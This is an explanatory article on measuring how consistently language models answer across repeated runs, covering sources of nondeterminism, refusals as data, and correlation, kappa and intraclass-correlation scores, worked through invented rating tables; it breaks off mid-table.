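# Correlation scores and bootstrap confidence intervals for the consistency of language model answers across repeated runs

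## What does it mean for a model to answer consistently across repeated runs?

A language model may give different answers when asked the same question twice in the same words. Consistency across repeated runs is the degree to which its answers stay the same. It matters when people use a model to measure things, such as the quality of essays, the topics of news stories or the tone of customer reviews. A common way to measure consistency is to have the model answer a fixed set of questions several times, correlate the answers between pairs of runs, and average the correlations. Researchers then report a bootstrap confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values computed by resampling the data many times.

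A run is one independent pass in which the model answers every question once under fixed settings. A question can also be a text, person or case that the model rates. Suppose a model rates the tone of six customer reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) in each of three runs. The ratings below are invented, and there are few enough of them to check any statistic by hand.

| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
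|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Q3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Q5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Q6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each row of the table holds one question, and each column holds one run. The prompt, meaning the wording or template used to ask the questions, is the same in every run. A researcher who tries a second wording gets a second table with the same rows.

These answers are discrete because they come from a fixed list. They are also ordinal because the list has an order, so 4 versus 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Nominal answers, such as "politics", "sport" and "business", have no order, so any two different answers disagree equally. Binary answers have only two options, such as yes and no. The model in the table gives the same rating on every run for only two of the six reviews, but its ratings of any one review never differ by more than a point, so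 whether it counts as consistent depends on the consistency score used.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. At each step the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how strongly the draw favours the top scorer. If token *i* has score *y*, its probability is

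$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model can answer only "3" or "4", and the logit for "4" is one unit higher than the logit for "3". The model answers "4" with probability 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.2. At temperature 1, two independent runs would agree on this question only about 61% of the time. Temperature 0 means always choosing the most likely token, so in theory it removes all the randomness.

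In practice, models often haven't answered consistently across repeated runs. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draws). The models ran on company servers in February 2025. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of the same model on the same task.

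Accuracy can hide much of the change between runs, since a model may get one question newly wrong and another newly right. Atil and colleagues therefore defined the total agreement rate, the percentage of questions on which all N runs give the same answer, right or wrong. TARr@N compares the raw text, and TARa@N compares the answer extracted from it. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had a TARa@10 of 99.6% on a navigation task and 50% on college mathematics. Its TARr@10 on the mathematics was zero, meaning that no question got the same text in all ten runs. For the invented ratings, TARa@3 is 2/6, or 33%, while runs 1 and 2 alone agree on four questions, or 67%. Adding runs can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged, so total agreement rates are comparable only if they use the same number of runs.

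When the same team ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on its own hardware without any speed optimisations, the output repeated exactly. This suggested that the variation came from the way companies serve models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave a fuller explanation in September 2025. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 after rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. The load from other customers therefore changes the last digits of the token scores. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and all later text builds on that token.

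Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the team switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies matched. A one-digit rating has far fewer tokens at which replies can diverge than a biography does, unless the model reasons at length before giving the digit. Atil and colleagues also found less agreement where outputs were longer.

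Exact repetition is now possible, but it slows the server. In the original test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 in the repeatable mode. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, offers the mode as an option still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance* documentation. *LLM-42* (January 2026) describes a server handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer, where throughput fell by 56% for all eleven. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why operators largely keep such modes for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (August 2026) presents a method that guarantees repeatable output by controlling the shape of each batch, with 15 to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving.

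Some hosted models are also more consistent across runs than the five from early 2025. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1 twice a day for a week on three multiple-choice benchmarks, at temperature 0 and with reasoning switched off. The two scores matched exactly every time. The 15% figure is best read as a finding about older models on the servers used at the time.

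The makers of newer models have withdrawn the temperature setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it unless reasoning effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra does not support. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. Outside researchers therefore cannot make these models choose the most likely token every time, and can learn how much the answers vary only by running the models repeatedly.

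Determinism arguably shouldn't settle whether a model is consistent, because it can hide a near tie between answers. A model that gives "4" a probability of 51% and "3" a probability of 49% will answer 4 in every run on a deterministic server at temperature 0. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against forced determinism and for studying the spread of answers.

### Repeatability, reproducibility, precision, reliability and accuracy

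A bathroom scale can be precise without being accurate. If someone who weighs 68 kg steps on it three times within a minute and reads 70.1, 70.2 and 70.1 kg, the scale is precise because the readings are close together, but inaccurate because they are about 2 kg above the true weight. (Precision here does not mean the classification metric or the number of digits a computer stores.)

Repeatability is agreement between measurements taken under the same conditions, such as on the same scale, on the same floor, within the same minute. Reproducibility is agreement after conditions change, such as when someone moves the scale from tiles to carpet. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models applies the first term to repeated runs under identical conditions and the second to runs under different conditions. The table of ratings above concerns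 repeatability, while comparing it with a table from another prompt or model version would concern reproducibility.

Reliability is the share of the variation in measurements that comes from real differences between the things measured. A scale whose readings vary by half a kilogram is highly reliable for adults who weigh between 50 and 100 kg, but poor for ranking newborns whose weights differ by a few hundred grams. The intraclass correlation measures this share, so a high correlation does not by itself mean that individual answers are precise.

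With a hosted model, conditions can change without the user's knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that providers insert the current date into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's text. GPT-5.1's scores on one benchmark were identical within each day but varied by up to 4% over the week. The team then tested nine openly available models, varying only the date, across all of 2024. On multiple-choice tasks, the gap between the best and worst dates reached 6%. The typical shift is much smaller, since that gap compares the extremes of a whole year. For Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of mean accuracy, compared with 0.61% across batch sizes. Even so, three runs on one afternoon don't measure quite the same kind of consistency as three runs on different days.

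### What makes runs independent

A consistency score treats each run as a separate attempt, so no information from one run should carry over to the next. Information carries over most obviously through the conversation, where a model that can see its earlier rating may repeat it, so each run needs a fresh context. Giving every question its own context also keeps the answer about one review from influencing the answer about the next.

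Caching can also inflate measured consistency. Some software stores the reply to a request and returns it when the identical request arrives again. Three runs through such a cache produce three copies of the same answers, so they agree perfectly even if the model would have answered differently each time.

With prefix caching, the server reuses stored intermediate calculations for the opening stretch of a text but still computes each answer afresh. The rounding can differ, so the output may depend on what the server handled earlier. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time and always choosing the most likely token. Without prefix reuse, every token was identical across runs in all ten configurations. With prefix reuse on, and the server's separate store of past conversations at its default setting, between 20.0 and 28.7% of episodes differed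 from run to run for one compressed model. Each episode was a chain of about ten requests in which the model operated software tools, so a single short rating should be affected less. Switching off prefix reuse, where the server allows it, removes this possible source of variation.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the seed, which controls the random draw, from batch-invariant serving, which addresses numerical differences. According to vLLM's documentation, combining a fixed seed with batch-invariant serving makes output repeat even at temperature 0.7. Three runs with the same seed then record the same draw three times, so measuring how much sampling changes the answers requires a different seed for each run. Seeds give weaker control on hosted services. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a "system fingerprint" that changes when the company alters its systems, and Microsoft warns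 that responses can vary even when both seed and fingerprint match.

The model version must also stay fixed. Providers offer dated or numbered versions for this purpose, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation calls snapshots. Default settings can change between versions. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that a request that leaves out the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, runs at "medium" on that model but ran at "high" on Claude Opus 5. A researcher who left out the setting and changed only the model name would also have changed the effort level. A usable record therefore lists the exact model, the date, the full prompt, the seed and every setting, including those left at their defaults.

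### Refusals and unparsable answers

Some cells in the table will not hold a valid answer. The model may decline to answer, or it may write a paragraph from which the parser, the script that extracts the answer, cannot recover a rating. Parsers also introduce errors. Atil and colleagues caution that their parser had many hard-coded parts, which limits how well their results generalize.

A script that checks only for errors will miss refusals on Claude Opus 5.5, because a declined request returns a successful response with a "refusal" label. Anthropic also offers a fallback that retries a refused request on another model. This is useful in a product, but in a consistency study it adds a different model's answer to the data.

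A researcher can count a refusal as its own category or treat it as missing. A researcher who treats it as missing can drop either the whole question or only the empty cell. The table below shows how much these choices affect the total agreement rate for the six reviews. In the middle column, the model refuses Q6 in all three runs. In the right-hand column, it refuses only Q2, and only in run 3.

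| Treatment of a refusal | Q6 refused in every run | Q2 refused in run 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Its own category | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Missing, whole question dropped | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Missing, only the empty cell dropped | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

When refusals are scored as a separate category, a model that refuses a question in every run counts as agreeing with itself, and dropping those refusals lowers the agreement rate. Refusals that occur in only some runs count as disagreement, so dropping them makes the model look more consistent. A separate category makes sense if the study is about the model's behavior, including its refusals. If the study is only about the ratings, treating refusals as missing is defensible, provided the researcher reports how many there were and in which runs.

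A refusal has no place on an ordinal scale from 1 to 5, which complicates calculating correlations. Coding it as 0 would treat it as an extremely negative review, and if a model refused the same question every time, those zeros would raise its correlation even though it never gave a rating. Unparsable answers should be coded separately from refusals, because a better parser can recover a misread rating but can't get one from a refusal.

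## How are two runs of discrete answers correlated?

The correlation between two runs is high when the questions that got high ratings in one run also got high ratings in the other. In the invented data below, a model rates eight customer reviews in three runs, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
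| Q4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Q6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Q7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Q8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Exact agreement, the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, is 6/8 for A and B, 6/8 for A and C, and 4/8 for B and C. No two runs differ by more than one point on any question.

### Pearson's correlation

Pearson's correlation, written *r*, starts from how far each answer lies above or below the mean of its own run. For each question it multiplies the two distances, so the product is positive when both answers fall on the same side of their means. It then adds up the products and divides by a term for the spread of each run, which keeps the result between −1 and 1:

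$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \; \sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the answers to question *i* in runs A and B, and the runs' means are $\bar a = 3$ and $\bar b = 3.25$.

| Question | A − 3 | B − 3.25 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | −2 | −2.25 | 4.50 |
| Q2 | −1 | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| Q3 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Q4 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Q5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
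| Q6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Q7 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Q8 | 2 | 1.75 | 3.50 |

The products add up to 12. The squared distances add up to 12 for run A and 13.5 for run B, so *r* = 12/√(12 × 13.5) = 0.943. The same steps give 10/√(12 × 9.5) = 0.937 for A and C, and 9.5/√(13.5 × 9.5) = 0.839 for B and C.

B and C disagree on half the questions but still correlate at 0.839, because each disagreement is only one point while the reviews range from one end of the scale to the other. Q1 and Q8, the two most extreme reviews, contribute 8 of the 12 units in the numerator of the correlation between A and B. The score therefore depends on how varied the questions are as well as on how consistent the model is.

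### Rank correlations and the distance between scale points

Pearson's *r* treats the scale points as equally spaced, although the step from "positive" to "very positive" may differ in size from the step from "negative" to "neutral". If a researcher codes "very positive" as 8 instead of 5, the order of the answers stays the same, but *r* for A and B drops from 0.943 to 0.844, mainly because the disagreement on Q7 is now four points wide.

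Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, avoids this by replacing each answer with its rank within the run and computing Pearson's *r* on the ranks. Tied answers each get the average of the positions they occupy. In run B, the three 3s occupy positions 3, 4 and 5, so each gets rank 4.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in run A | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
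| Rank in run B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Both rows of ranks have a mean of 4.5. The products of the paired deviations from that mean add up to 37.75, and the squared deviations add up to 40.5 and 39.5, so ρ = 37.75/√(40.5 × 39.5) = 0.944. Many textbooks give a shortcut based on the squared differences between ranks, but it is exact only without ties. Here it gives 0.946. The error is small, but a five-point scale produces many ties, so the full calculation is safer.

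Spearman's ρ still uses distances between answers, but it derives them from the data. In run B, the answers 1 and 2 are one rank apart, while 2 and 3 are two ranks apart because three answers are tied at 3.

Kendall's tau-b uses nothing but order. It looks at every pair of questions and asks whether the two runs put them in the same order (a concordant pair) or in opposite orders (a discordant pair). With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs,

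$$\tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}$$

where $n_0$ is the number of pairs of questions, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second run. Eight questions make 28 pairs. Run A has 3 tied pairs and run B has 4. Of the rest, 22 pairs are concordant and none is discordant, so τ<sub>b</sub> = 22/√(25 × 24) = 0.898. The value is below 1 even though the runs never reverse the order of two reviews, because five pairs are tied in one run and not in the other. An older version, tau-a, divides by all 28 pairs. It would give run A a correlation of only 0.89 with an exact copy of itself, which makes it a poor choice for discrete answers.

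*A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) simulated two raters scoring 200 items on a five-point scale, 10,000 times under each of eight conditions. Pearson's *r* and Spearman's coefficient were within 0.10 of each other every time. When agreement was high and the raters had equal means and spreads, Kendall's tau-b was that close to Pearson's *r* in only 6,956 of 10,000 simulations. A tau-b of 0.80 and an *r* of 0.80 therefore shouldn't be read as the same level of consistency.

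Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients can differ when the relationship is curved. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on scoring machine translation, compares a noisy but roughly linear metric with one that ranks everything perfectly but follows a curve. Pearson's *r* is higher for the first metric, while Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients are higher for the second. Two runs of one model use the scale in the same way, so a strong curve is unlikely, and I expect the two coefficients to be close in most repeated-run studies.

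Some studies correlate continuous scores instead of discrete answers. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) computed Spearman correlations between two sessions in which GPT models rated metaphors. They took the three most likely ratings from the API and averaged them, weighted by probability. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5-turbo gave a probability of 0.768 to the rating 2, 0.195 to 3 and 0.037 to 1, for a weighted average of 2.158. Such averages have few ties and avoid the randomness of sampling a single rating, so their correlations should be higher than those of single answers from the same model. The two kinds of correlation are therefore not comparable.

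### Yes-or-no answers

With binary answers coded 0 and 1, Pearson's *r* becomes the phi coefficient, φ. Suppose the eight ratings had recorded only whether a review is at least neutral, meaning 3 or higher. Runs A and B then give this table of counts:

| | B: yes | B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **A: yes** | 5 | 0 |
| **A: no** | 1 | 2 |

Phi multiplies the two counts on the agreeing diagonal, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

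$$\varphi = \frac{5\times 2 - 0\times 1}{\sqrt{5\times 3\times 6\times 2}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{180}} = 0.745$$

Putting the zeros and ones into Pearson's formula also gives φ. So do Spearman's ρ and Kendall's tau-b, as Silveira and Siqueira (2022) show in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, so it doesn't matter which of the three is used. The cut-off still matters a great deal. If "yes" means 4 or higher, runs A and B agree on every question and φ is 1.

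### Answers without an order

Nominal answers have no inherent numeric values, so any codes a researcher assigns to them are arbitrary. Suppose a model sorts six news stories by topic. In the first run, it labels them politics, politics, sport, sport, business, business. In the second run, it labels the fourth story business and the rest as before.

| Codes | First run | Second run | Pearson's *r* |
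|---|---|---|---|
| politics 1, sport 2, business 3 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 0.91 |
| sport 1, politics 2, business 3 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 0.55 |

Both rows contain the same answers and differ only in how they are coded. The second coding puts sport and business two points apart instead of one, so the same disagreement lowers the correlation far more. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) also rules out Pearson's correlation for nominal data. The exception is data with only two options, because swapping the codes in both runs does not change φ.

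Cohen's kappa, written κ, needs no codes. It starts from exact agreement, $p_o$, and corrects it for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

$p_e$ is the sum, over all categories, of the first run's share multiplied by the second run's share. For the news stories, the first run assigns each topic to a third of the stories, and the second assigns 2/6 to politics, 1/6 to sport and 3/6 to business, so $p_e$ = 1/3. Exact agreement is 5/6, so κ = (5/6 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.75. Numbering the topics differently would not change this value. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

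The correction for chance matters because raw agreement can mislead. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page, describes two observers who agree on 68% of subjects, which is exactly the agreement that two unrelated sets of ratings would produce.

Kappa also works on ordered answers, though it counts 4 versus 5 as just as bad as 1 versus 5. Weighted kappa fixes this by giving larger disagreements more weight. The quadratic version weights each disagreement by its squared size, and this is how it compares on the eight reviews:

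| Runs | Exact agreement | Kappa | Quadratic kappa | Pearson's *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6/8 | 0.686 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| A and C | 6/8 | 0.673 | 0.909 | 0.937 |
| B and C | 4/8 | 0.396 | 0.826 | 0.839 |

The same sixteen ratings give a kappa of 0.396, which is only "fair" on a widely used scale from the statisticians Landis and Koch, and a correlation of 0.839, which many readers would call strong. Weighted kappa also depends on the choice of weights. With linear weights, which use the plain size of the disagreement, A and B get 0.826 instead of 0.923. De Raadt and colleagues cite critics who reject weighted kappa for that reason.

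When nearly all answers fall in one category, kappa can be low despite high agreement. Suppose two runs answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Both answer "no" to 94 of them, and each answers "yes" to three that the other answers "no". They agree on 94% of questions, but the agreement expected by chance is 94.2%, so κ is −0.03. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three different models annotated the same answers. They agreed often in one category, but kappa was low because nearly every annotation was "False".

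Statisticians disagree about which coefficient to use here. Silveira and Siqueira compared ten coefficients on more than a million two-by-two tables and preferred a simpler one, Holley and Guilford's G. It is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, which is 0.88 in the example. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, object to the same coefficient under another name because it assumes that every answer is equally likely by chance. I think the choice should depend on the purpose of the study. If the researcher is looking for the rare "yes" cases, a kappa near zero is a fair description, because no case got a "yes" in both runs. If a correct "no" is just as useful, 0.88 is a better description. Printing the table of counts lets readers judge.

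### Association without agreement

Cramér's V is another common statistic for nominal answers, but it measures something different. It starts from chi-squared, χ², which compares each count in the table with the count expected if the runs were unrelated. For *n* questions and *k* categories used in both runs,

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)}}$$

V runs from 0, no association, to 1, where knowing one run's answer is enough to know the other's. Suppose the second run now calls every politics story sport, every sport story business and every business story politics:

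| | Second: politics | Second: sport | Second: business |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: politics** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **First: sport** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **First: business** | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the runs were unrelated, every cell would have an expected count of 2/3. The three filled cells contribute 8/3 each to χ² and the six empty ones 2/3 each, for a total of 12. So V = √(12/(6 × 2)) = 1, even though the runs disagree on every story. Kappa is −0.5. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) explains that disagreement inflates χ² just as agreement does. With two options, V is the absolute value of φ, so two runs that always contradict each other have a V of 1 and a φ of −1.

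A pattern this regular would be strange behaviour for a model, but a bug could easily produce it. If a researcher rotates the order of the options between runs and the script records only the letter chosen, a model that always picks the same topic will appear to change its answer every time. A high V with a low kappa is therefore a good reason to check the labels. Kappa is still the better consistency score. V also tends to be too high when there are few questions and many categories.

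### Shifts between runs

Pearson's *r* also measures association, so it can miss disagreement between ordered answers. If every answer in run B were one point higher, ignoring that the scale stops at 5, the mean would rise from 3.25 to 4.25. Each answer would be as far from the mean as before, so *r* with run A would still be 0.943, but exact agreement would fall from 6/8 to 0/8.

Quadratic kappa does change with the shift, because its formula includes the difference between the means. It is twice the sum of products over the eight questions, divided by the two sums of squares plus *n* times the squared difference in means. The shift lowers it from 24/(12 + 13.5 + 0.5) = 0.923 to 24/(12 + 13.5 + 12.5) = 0.632. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reading correlations as measures of association for this reason, and describes the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalises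 differences in mean and spread.

A correlation does not show whether one rater consistently scores higher than another, which is a serious problem when comparing different raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve models that graded essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model scored 30 points above human graders and the harshest scored 189 points below them, so a student's grade could depend heavily on which model marked the essay.

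Repeated runs of one model, by contrast, are draws from the same process, provided the prompt, settings and model version stay fixed. Their means should therefore differ only by chance, and by less as the number of questions grows. In the eight-question example, the means of runs A and B differ by 0.25 because two answers moved up by a point. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), GPT-4.1 predicted baseball fans' ratings of a game from their written comments in three runs, each covering more than 10,000 comments. The predictions averaged 0.96 points below the fans' own ratings in every run, so the runs did not shift relative to one another.

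The argument fails if the runs are not interchangeable, for example because a provider updated the model between them or a researcher changed the prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives a simulated example in which repeated runs of one prompt and model have a reliability of 0.93, but the reliability falls to 0.74 when differences between prompts and models are counted as error. Reporting the mean of each run alongside *r* requires no extra data, and a difference between the means that is too large for chance suggests that something changed between the runs.

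### When a run gives only one answer

If a run gives the same answer to every question, *r* is undefined. Suppose a fourth run rates all eight reviews 3. Every answer equals the mean, so every distance from the mean is zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Spearman's ρ, Kendall's tau-b, φ and Cramér's V are undefined in the same way. Kappa is 0 when only one of the runs is constant, but it is undefined when both runs give the same single answer throughout, even though their exact agreement is 100%.

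This can easily happen with yes-or-no questions, for example when a model answers "no" to every item on a list of rare problems. Most software returns a missing value, which some averaging functions then skip without warning. Replacing the missing value with 0 would make a perfectly repeatable run look inconsistent, while using 1 would report a correlation that the data can't support. It is better to report the correlation as undefined and give the exact agreement next to it.

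## How are several runs combined into one score?

Three runs form three pairs, and the simplest way to get one score is to average the three correlations. For runs A, B and C, the mean pairwise correlation is (0.943 + 0.937 + 0.839)/3 = 0.906. With *k* runs there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so five runs give 10 correlations and ten runs give 45.

Holmes, Ye and colleagues (2023) used this score in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, where they put 100 multiple-choice questions about eye medicine to three models, five times each. The mean correlation across trials was 0.83 for GPT-4, 0.59 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for PaLM 2. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

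The ophthalmology paper doesn't make clear which numbers went into the correlations. Another paper with the same first author, on a different medical exam, is more explicit. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on a Highly-specialized Topic, Radiation Oncology Physics*, Holmes, Liu and colleagues (2023) averaged the Pearson correlations over all pairs of trials to measure how consistently a model scored. That suggests they correlated right-or-wrong marks, not the letters chosen. If so, a model that picks B in one trial and C in the next, both wrong, counts as consistent. They also reworded the instructions for every trial, so their correlations reflect prompt changes as well as run-to-run noise.

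### Why the correlation is a ratio of variances

Suppose that every question has an expected answer, meaning the average of the answers the model would give over endlessly many runs. The answer to question *i* in run *j* is then

$$x_{ij} = \mu + q_i + e_{ij}$$

where μ is the overall mean, $q_i$ is how far the expected answer to question *i* lies from that mean, and $e_{ij}$ is the noise in one particular run. The between-question variance, $\sigma_b^2$, is the variance of the $q_i$. The within-question variance, $\sigma_w^2$, is the variance of the noise.

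A correlation is a covariance divided by the spread of the two runs. Two runs share $q_i$, because they answer the same questions, but each has its own independent noise. Only the shared part contributes to the covariance on average, so the covariance is $\sigma_b^2$. The variance of the answers within either run is $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$r \approx \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

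This ratio is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is 1 if there is no noise and the questions have different expected answers, and 0 if all the questions have the same expected answer. The mean pairwise correlation therefore estimates the ICC. The two are only approximately equal for a real set of runs, because with few questions the noise in two runs can be correlated by chance.

The argument holds even if the noise doesn't follow a bell curve or is larger for some questions than for others. This matters for discrete answers, because a review with an expected rating of 4.9 has almost no room to vary upwards. If the variance of the noise differs between questions, $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance.

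For yes-or-no answers coded 1 and 0, the expected answer to question $i$ is the probability of a "yes", written $p_i$, and the noise variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives this formula for programming problems that a model passes or fails. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half. The between-question variance is 0.4² = 0.16 and the noise variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so two runs should correlate at about 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64.

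The same reasoning gives a rough check on the ophthalmology figures. By the paper's counts, GPT-4 got 45% of the questions right in all five trials and 37% wrong in all five, which leaves 18% with mixed results. If the mixed questions are spread evenly over one, two, three and four correct answers, their average within-question variance is 0.25. Averaged over all the questions, it is 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.045. Overall, 54% of the answers are then correct, so the total variance is 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248. The predicted correlation is 1 − 0.045/0.248 = 0.82, close to the 0.83 Holmes and colleagues reported. For GPT-3.5, with 24% always right and 34% always wrong, the prediction is 0.58 and the reported value is 0.59. So the ophthalmology study very probably correlated right-or-wrong marks too.

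### Calculating the ICC

One can also estimate the ICC from only the mean and the variance of each question's answers across the runs, without correlating any pairs.

| Question | Run A | Run B | Run C | Mean | Variance across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Q2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Q3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| Q4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Q5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
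| Q6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Q7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | 0.33 |
| Q8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.167. Statisticians call this the within mean square, $MS_W$, and it estimates the within-question variance. The variance of the eight question means is 1.556. Multiplying it by the number of runs gives the between mean square, $MS_B$ = 4.667. The ICC is then

$$\text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W} = \frac{4.667-0.167}{4.667+2\times 0.167} = 0.90$$

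The subtraction in the numerator corrects for noise left in the question means. A question's mean over three runs still contains a third of the noise variance, so the means vary more than the expected answers do. Here, subtracting 0.167/3 = 0.056 from the variance of the means, 1.556, leaves a between-question variance of 1.5. As a check, 1.5/(1.5 + 0.167) is again 0.90.

Leaving out the correction has a large effect when the noise is large and there are few runs, but little effect when the noise is small. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, estimated the between-question variance from the question means without subtracting the noise. For GPT-4o with web search on 53 questions, their ICC fell from 0.648 with two runs to 0.561 with 64. They interpreted this as the estimate stabilizing, and recommended 8 to 16 runs for questions of this kind. But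 if the 64-run figure is about right, the missing correction alone would raise a two-run estimate to 0.64, which accounts for nearly the whole fall. With the correction, extra runs still make the estimate less uncertain, but they don't steadily lower it.

The corrected estimate can fall below zero when the questions differ less than noise alone would make them differ. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated scores for explanations of a model's internal features, reports an ICC of −0.021 for one type of score and describes it as less consistent than chance. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) treats a negative value as an unlucky estimate, since the true ratio of variances can't be negative. The second reading is more convincing here, because the 95% interval ran from −0.073 to 0.036, which includes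 zero.

The ICC also works better than the mean pairwise correlation when a run gives every item the same rating. If a fourth run rates all eight reviews 3, its correlations with the other runs are undefined. If the software skips them, the mean stays at 0.906. The ICC over all four runs is 0.62.

### Which form of the ICC suits repeated runs

The form above, ICC(1,1), is the "one-way" ICC. The first 1 stands for the one-way statistical model, and the second means that the score describes a single answer, not an average. The one-way model has no term for differences between runs, so it treats the answers to a question as interchangeable draws.

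A good score for independent runs with fixed settings shouldn't depend on the run labels. If every question has its own fresh context, only the label "run A" connects the first answer to Q1 with the first answer to Q2, so the labels are arbitrary. In the table, four questions have one answer that differs from the other two. Moving all four of those answers into run C would raise the mean pairwise correlation from 0.906 to 0.94, although the model's three answers to each question would be the same. The one-way ICC would stay at 0.90.

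The other two common forms allow for runs that differ systematically, for example because one of them is more lenient throughout.

- ICC(2,1) treats the shifts between runs as random draws from a wider population, as with a random sample of human graders. It counts the variance of these shifts as error, so it measures absolute agreement.
- ICC(3,1) treats the shifts as fixed properties of the particular runs or graders in the study. It leaves them out of the error, so it measures whether the runs keep the same order and spacing.

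The table below compares the forms on the eight reviews, first with the original answers and then with every answer in run B raised by one point, again ignoring that the scale stops at 5.

| Score | Original runs | Run B raised by one point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise correlation | 0.906 | 0.906 |
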